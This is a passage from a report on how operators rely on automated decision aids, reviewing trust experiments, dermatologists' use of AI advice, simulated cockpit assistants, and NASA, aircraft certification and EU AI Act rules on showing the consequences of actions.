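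Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. They had 80 students inspect pictures of products for faults, first alone and then with a system that advised them to pass or reject each one. Half the students had a system that was more accurate than they were, and half had one that was less accurate. Within each half, some learned after every decision whether they had been right. The researchers reported performance as d′, which corresponds roughly to these accuracy rates if people make both kinds of error equally often.

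| | More accurate system | Less accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 90% | 70% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Students with system, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Students with system and feedback | 89% | 79% |

The results did not support the hypothesis. Students rated their self-confidence at about 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the less accurate system at 2.5. They should therefore have ignored it, but they followed some of its advice and did worse than they had alone. With the more accurate system, trust and self-confidence were about equal, and students without feedback did not rely on it enough.

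Students who trusted the system more before the main task relied more on its advice to pass a product (r = 0.31), but trust did not predict whether they followed its advice to reject one. Their self-confidence predicted neither behavior. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the system as a teammate, so they give its advice some weight and also feel obliged to contribute, regardless of whether they or the system is better at the task.

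The test measured trust and self-confidence with one question each, and a score of 3 for trust may not mean the same as a score of 3 for self-confidence. It also measured general attitudes, although a person might trust a system on one decision and not on the next. In a stronger test, participants would estimate before each decision how likely they and the system each were to be right.

Trust can also rise without performance improving. In Knocton, Hunter and colleagues' *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), 70 adults searched sonar images for mines with the help of an automatic detector. Those who knew how often the detector raised false alarms trusted it more than those who did not, but they were no better at finding mines and no more confident in their own ability.

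### Dermatologists and wrong advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied trust in AI among 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists judged whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant, then saw an AI system's assessment and could revise their answers. The researchers arranged for the system to be right in 19 cases and wrong in 5.

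The dermatologists seldom changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer in 10% of cases. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 86%. Overall, their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, although the system was right 79% of the time. (The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, which lowers the doctors' scores.)

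Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its help when they were wrong, but also more likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one. Both relationships were weak. Trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation according to the published figures, but the test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The doctors' confidence in their first answers, estimated from how far they had moved a slider towards either end, did not alter the relationship between trust and reliance.

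The dermatologists rated their trust after finishing, so following the advice may have led them to report more trust. The study also did not vary the information on the screen. It therefore cannot show that a display that raises trust would make doctors accept more wrong advice, but it does suggest that higher trust is not a good sign in itself.

### How a prediction could make wrong advice more persuasive

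A predicted consequence can help an operator catch an error. If the screen recommends shutting down A and predicts a restart within ten minutes, an operator who has seen the empty tanks will know that something is wrong. But the specific prediction may make the advice more convincing to an operator who has not seen them.

The operator may be counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the system's advice is right 80% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. The system then displays a prediction, which always supports the advice because the system calculates both from the same data. The prediction adds no evidence, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. If the operator treats it as an independent second opinion that is also right 80% of the time, the odds become 16 to 1, and the operator is 94% sure of advice that is right 80% of the time.

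If this effect were strong, it would have appeared in the vehicle experiments, where wrong advice came with wrong figures. In the 2024 experiment, students rejected wrong advice about as often with the figures as without them. But the fuller display also showed the working, which could have helped some students find errors while the figures persuaded others, and the average would hide both effects.

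A direct test would give trained operators the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, in one of four versions:

- the recommendation alone;
- the recommendation with accurate predictions for acting and for waiting;
- the recommendation with predictions that are wrong whenever the advice is wrong, for the same reason;
- the recommendation with an equal amount of accurate detail that has no bearing on the choice.

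The researchers would record what each operator intended to do before seeing the advice, what the operator finally chose, and how sure the operator was of that choice. If operators rejected wrong advice less often when it came with faulty predictions than when it came with irrelevant detail, the predictions themselves would have made the advice more persuasive. If they rejected wrong advice more often with accurate predictions than with the recommendation alone, showing the consequences would have helped them catch errors.

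Such a test would need about 350 decisions on wrong recommendations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 70% to 60%. If each operator receives ten wrong recommendations, that means at least 35 operators per version, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

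## What operators ask for and what design rules require

Designers usually ask operators what they want to see and check what the rules require, rather than waiting for experiments on this scale. Pilots have asked for several kinds of information about consequences, and a NASA standard explicitly requires such information.

### A shutdown checklist on a timer

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested an assistant that can carry out a checklist on its own. Four pilots took turns in a simulated Airbus A330 at Cranfield University in England, each flying alone as if the other pilot had fallen ill. During cruise near London, the left engine's oil overheated, and the assistant started the checklist for shutting down that engine. Its screen listed the steps, with a countdown beside the current one. If the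 pilot did not interrupt within 5 to 10 seconds, the assistant carried out the step.

Because of the countdown, a Cranfield pilot who did nothing let the shutdown continue, whereas an island operator who does nothing leaves engine A running. Omission bias might therefore have favoured the shutdown in the Cranfield case. The assistant also left some critical steps to the pilot, and one pilot watched a countdown run out before realising that they had to act.

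The pilots had helped plan the assistant's tasks, and they considered the engine master switch too significant to leave to the system alone. In interviews of about 20 minutes after each session, all four were concerned that the countdowns left too little time to take in the intended actions and their consequences.

The pilots also wanted to do other things first. The aircraft could not hold its altitude on one engine, so the pilot needed to increase thrust on the other engine and arrange a descent with air traffic control. The assistant went ahead with the shutdown without setting that thrust. The pilots evidently knew what losing an engine would do, so displaying a line about losing altitude would have added little. They had too little time and too little control over the order of the steps. One pilot, who said "I'd rather leave that engine running," would have overruled the checklist altogether.

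The pilots suggested a much longer delay and a button to start the automatic actions. Saunders and colleagues proposed critical switches that need one movement from the system and another from the pilot, which would restore some of the two-person confirmation that a pilot flying alone has lost. The pilots did not agree on everything. One warned that a long countdown would draw the pilot's attention away from almost everything else. Another wanted a spoken message after the engine had shut down, which would keep the pilot informed but come too late to affect the choice.

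The study involved only four pilots (two military, one commercial and test, and one private) and one kind of fault. Saunders and colleagues varied how the assistant communicated (through colours, speech or moving throttle levers) but not what it said about consequences. They analysed the pilots' comments, not the quality of their decisions. The study therefore shows that these pilots wanted time to consider the consequences, but not whether disclosing those consequences would have improved their decisions.

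### What pilots want to know after a failure

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which developed the risk display for crews with two damaged engines, has since asked many more pilots about cockpit assistants. DLR says it intends one such assistant, the Virtual Co-Pilot, partly for faults that lead to many others.

In early interviews for *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), seven airline pilots asked for a system that would interpret technical faults and assess their effect on the flight. Existing messages could be too complex or take too long to interpret in a critical situation. An island operator might make the same request on seeing "starting-air pressure zero" when the important fact is that A cannot restart.

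DLR then built an advisory system that rates the airports a crew could divert to. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes a test in which seven airline pilots used the system in five simulated emergencies. The pilots said it helped them choose an airport and consider more options. They also wanted it to show their "Plan B" options at the destination and how much fuel would remain on approach.

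Some of the pilots misread what the system already showed. Small green and red arrows indicated how much weight the system gave to each factor, but some pilots took them for predictions that conditions would improve or worsen. The pilots also disagreed about whether a red value was outside a limit or merely unfavourable.

In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz asked 14 pilots to use a similar tool to choose airports during video calls. The tool combined the effects of a failure with weather and runway data, and calculated how much runway would be left after landing. In one scenario, a jammed rudder meant the aircraft could not land safely in a crosswind above 15 knots. Pilots could use that limit to rule out airports, which is more useful than knowing only that the rudder has jammed.

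The other scenario involved an irreversible action. A hydraulic leak meant the crew could lower the wheels but not raise them again. If they then had to abandon the landing, the extra drag would greatly increase fuel consumption and limit which other airports they could reach. The tool ranked airports by five equally weighted factors: spare runway, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. It did not include the fuel needed to fly to a second airport with the wheels down. An airport could therefore rank highly even if the crew could not reach another one after abandoning the landing.

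Thirteen of the 14 pilots thought the tool's airport filter did not cover their airlines' needs. Pilots suggested adding criteria such as maintenance, medical care and several independent runways, in case one closed at short notice. Like the request for a "Plan B", the request for spare runways is about what the crew could still do if the first choice went wrong. The island's operator needs the same kind of information about restarting A.

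Pilots were less enthusiastic about the screen that compared airports side by side. It drew a bar for each factor, scaled to the largest value in the list, so adding or removing one airport could change the other bars. Four pilots said this scaling made the bars harder to interpret, and most found the screen very complex. They may have disliked this particular design rather than the idea of comparing outcomes.

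None of this measures whether the information improved decisions. Paul and colleagues did not test a condition without the tool, and the pilots could not operate it themselves. Würfel and Flemisch planned to compare crews with and without their system in later work.

Ternus compared two displays in a simulator study with 18 pilots. The system monitored the weather and the route on normal flights, and one group received more detailed explanations than the other. In the second session, the group with more detail felt more strongly that it had enough information to trust the system adequately. The other measures of trust showed no significant difference. The study tested explanations and trust, so it does not show whether predicted consequences help pilots make decisions.

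DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports that 14 pilots tested the Virtual Co-Pilot and a related Remote Co-Pilot in further simulator trials, and that both showed great potential for reducing workload. Later that year, 21 commercial pilots tried another assistant, AIR-DA, in a simulator study of workload and situation awareness announced by DLR (2025). They flew three situations both with and without it, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. That is a better design for measuring the assistant's overall effect, but it can't show whether any benefit comes from its advice, its alerts or the work it takes over.

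### NASA's requirement for decision aids

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. One, from NASA's human-system standard for spaceflight (2023), comes close to defining consequence disclosure: "Decision aid systems shall provide explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions." The standard's July 2026 revision contains the same sentence.

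In that revision, NASA explains that operators need to know why a system recommends an action and what the action would lead to in order to make an informed decision. It adds that providing this information should not significantly disrupt the operator's task. The explanation cites no study. The introduction to the standard's automation rules cites research for a different claim, that more automation can improve performance while reducing situation awareness and skill.

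The requirement does not specify whether "potential actions" include doing nothing. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring automated systems to show their projected future state, including possible failures and the uncertainty of the projection. On the island, the system could show "bearing seizes in about 40 minutes". But the standard does not require designers to put this beside the consequences of shutting down, where the operator could compare them.

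Other rules require operators to confirm critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive commands before the system completes them, and require irreversible controls to look or feel different from ordinary ones. A prompt that asked only "Are you sure?" would satisfy the confirmation rule as worded. The island's operator would learn about the lost restart only if the designer also applied the rule on decision aids.

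NASA also requires systems to indicate whether the person or the machine should perform an operation, which would have helped the Cranfield pilot who waited for the countdown. Another rule requires decision aids to tell the operator when a problem is beyond the aid's capability. This matters when faults combine, although an aid that has no information about the air leak may also fail to detect that it can't handle the problem. All the rules on automation make an exception when a person has too little time to intervene successfully.

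Mavridou and colleagues placed the quoted requirement in a category called "decision transparency", along with requirements to explain a system's reasoning. The category contains 23 of their original 361 requirements and 23 of another 448 gathered to test the taxonomy. In the second collection, 8 of the 61 aerospace requirements belong to the category, and none of the 61 from emergency response do. These figures show how often designers and regulators ask for some kind of explanation, but not how many of the requirements mention consequences or whether meeting them helps anyone.

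### Aircraft certification and the EU AI Act

The European and US certification rules for large aircraft both include requirement 25.1302, which covers equipment that pilots use. The equipment's controls and information must let the crew know how their actions affect the aircraft or its systems, if safe operation requires that awareness. This is narrower than NASA's requirement because a manufacturer could meet it with feedback after the action. For example, a light showing that a fuel valve has opened makes pilots aware of what they have done, but it does not help them decide whether to open it.

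The certification rule also requires manufacturers, as far as practicable, to help crews manage their errors. It does not specifically require a warning that an action is irreversible or a prediction of what will happen if the crew waits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Those people must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The article does not explicitly require a prediction of what will happen if they accept or reject the advice. They can reverse a recommendation to shut down engine A, but this does not restart the engine if it has already stopped.

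The Act treats AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so Article 14 could apply to the island's system. It does not apply directly to aircraft equipment, which has its own safety legislation. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply.

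| Rule | Consequences of acting | Consequences of inaction | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA spaceflight standard | Decision aids must provide them | Partly covered by projections of the system's future state | Operator must confirm the command |
| Aircraft rule 25.1302 | Crew must be able to know the effects, if safety requires it | No specific requirement | No specific requirement, but equipment must help crews manage errors |
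| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement, but people can override or reverse the output |

Neither the certification rule nor Article 14 cites experiments, which is normal for legal requirements because they set out what a manufacturer must do. Regulators may have good reasons for the requirements, including past accidents, but the wording is not evidence that a particular display works.

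### When a requested or compliant display does harm

Operators' requests are useful because operators know the job. The Cranfield pilots noticed that the assistant had left out a step needed to keep the aircraft at its altitude. But the same pilots found the assistant's timings too short once they were flying, even though the timings were based on their own estimates. Requests made in a planning meeting may not suit operators in an emergency. Even after using a display, operators may prefer one that leads them to worse choices, as the helicopter pilots in Delft did.

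The operators who take part in these studies may also be unrepresentative. Paul and colleagues recruited pilots who had expressed interest in earlier studies, and five of the 13 who described their background had already taken part in DLR research. Pilots who volunteer to evaluate assistants may like them more than other pilots do, or be better at using them.

A design rule has a different weakness, which is that a display can comply with it and still make decisions worse. In the earlier example, trusting a fallible display about whether A can restart may help in a plant that often loses its starting air but do harm in one that rarely does. The operator might ask for the display in either plant, and an inspector who checked only that it showed the consequences of a shutdown would approve it in both.
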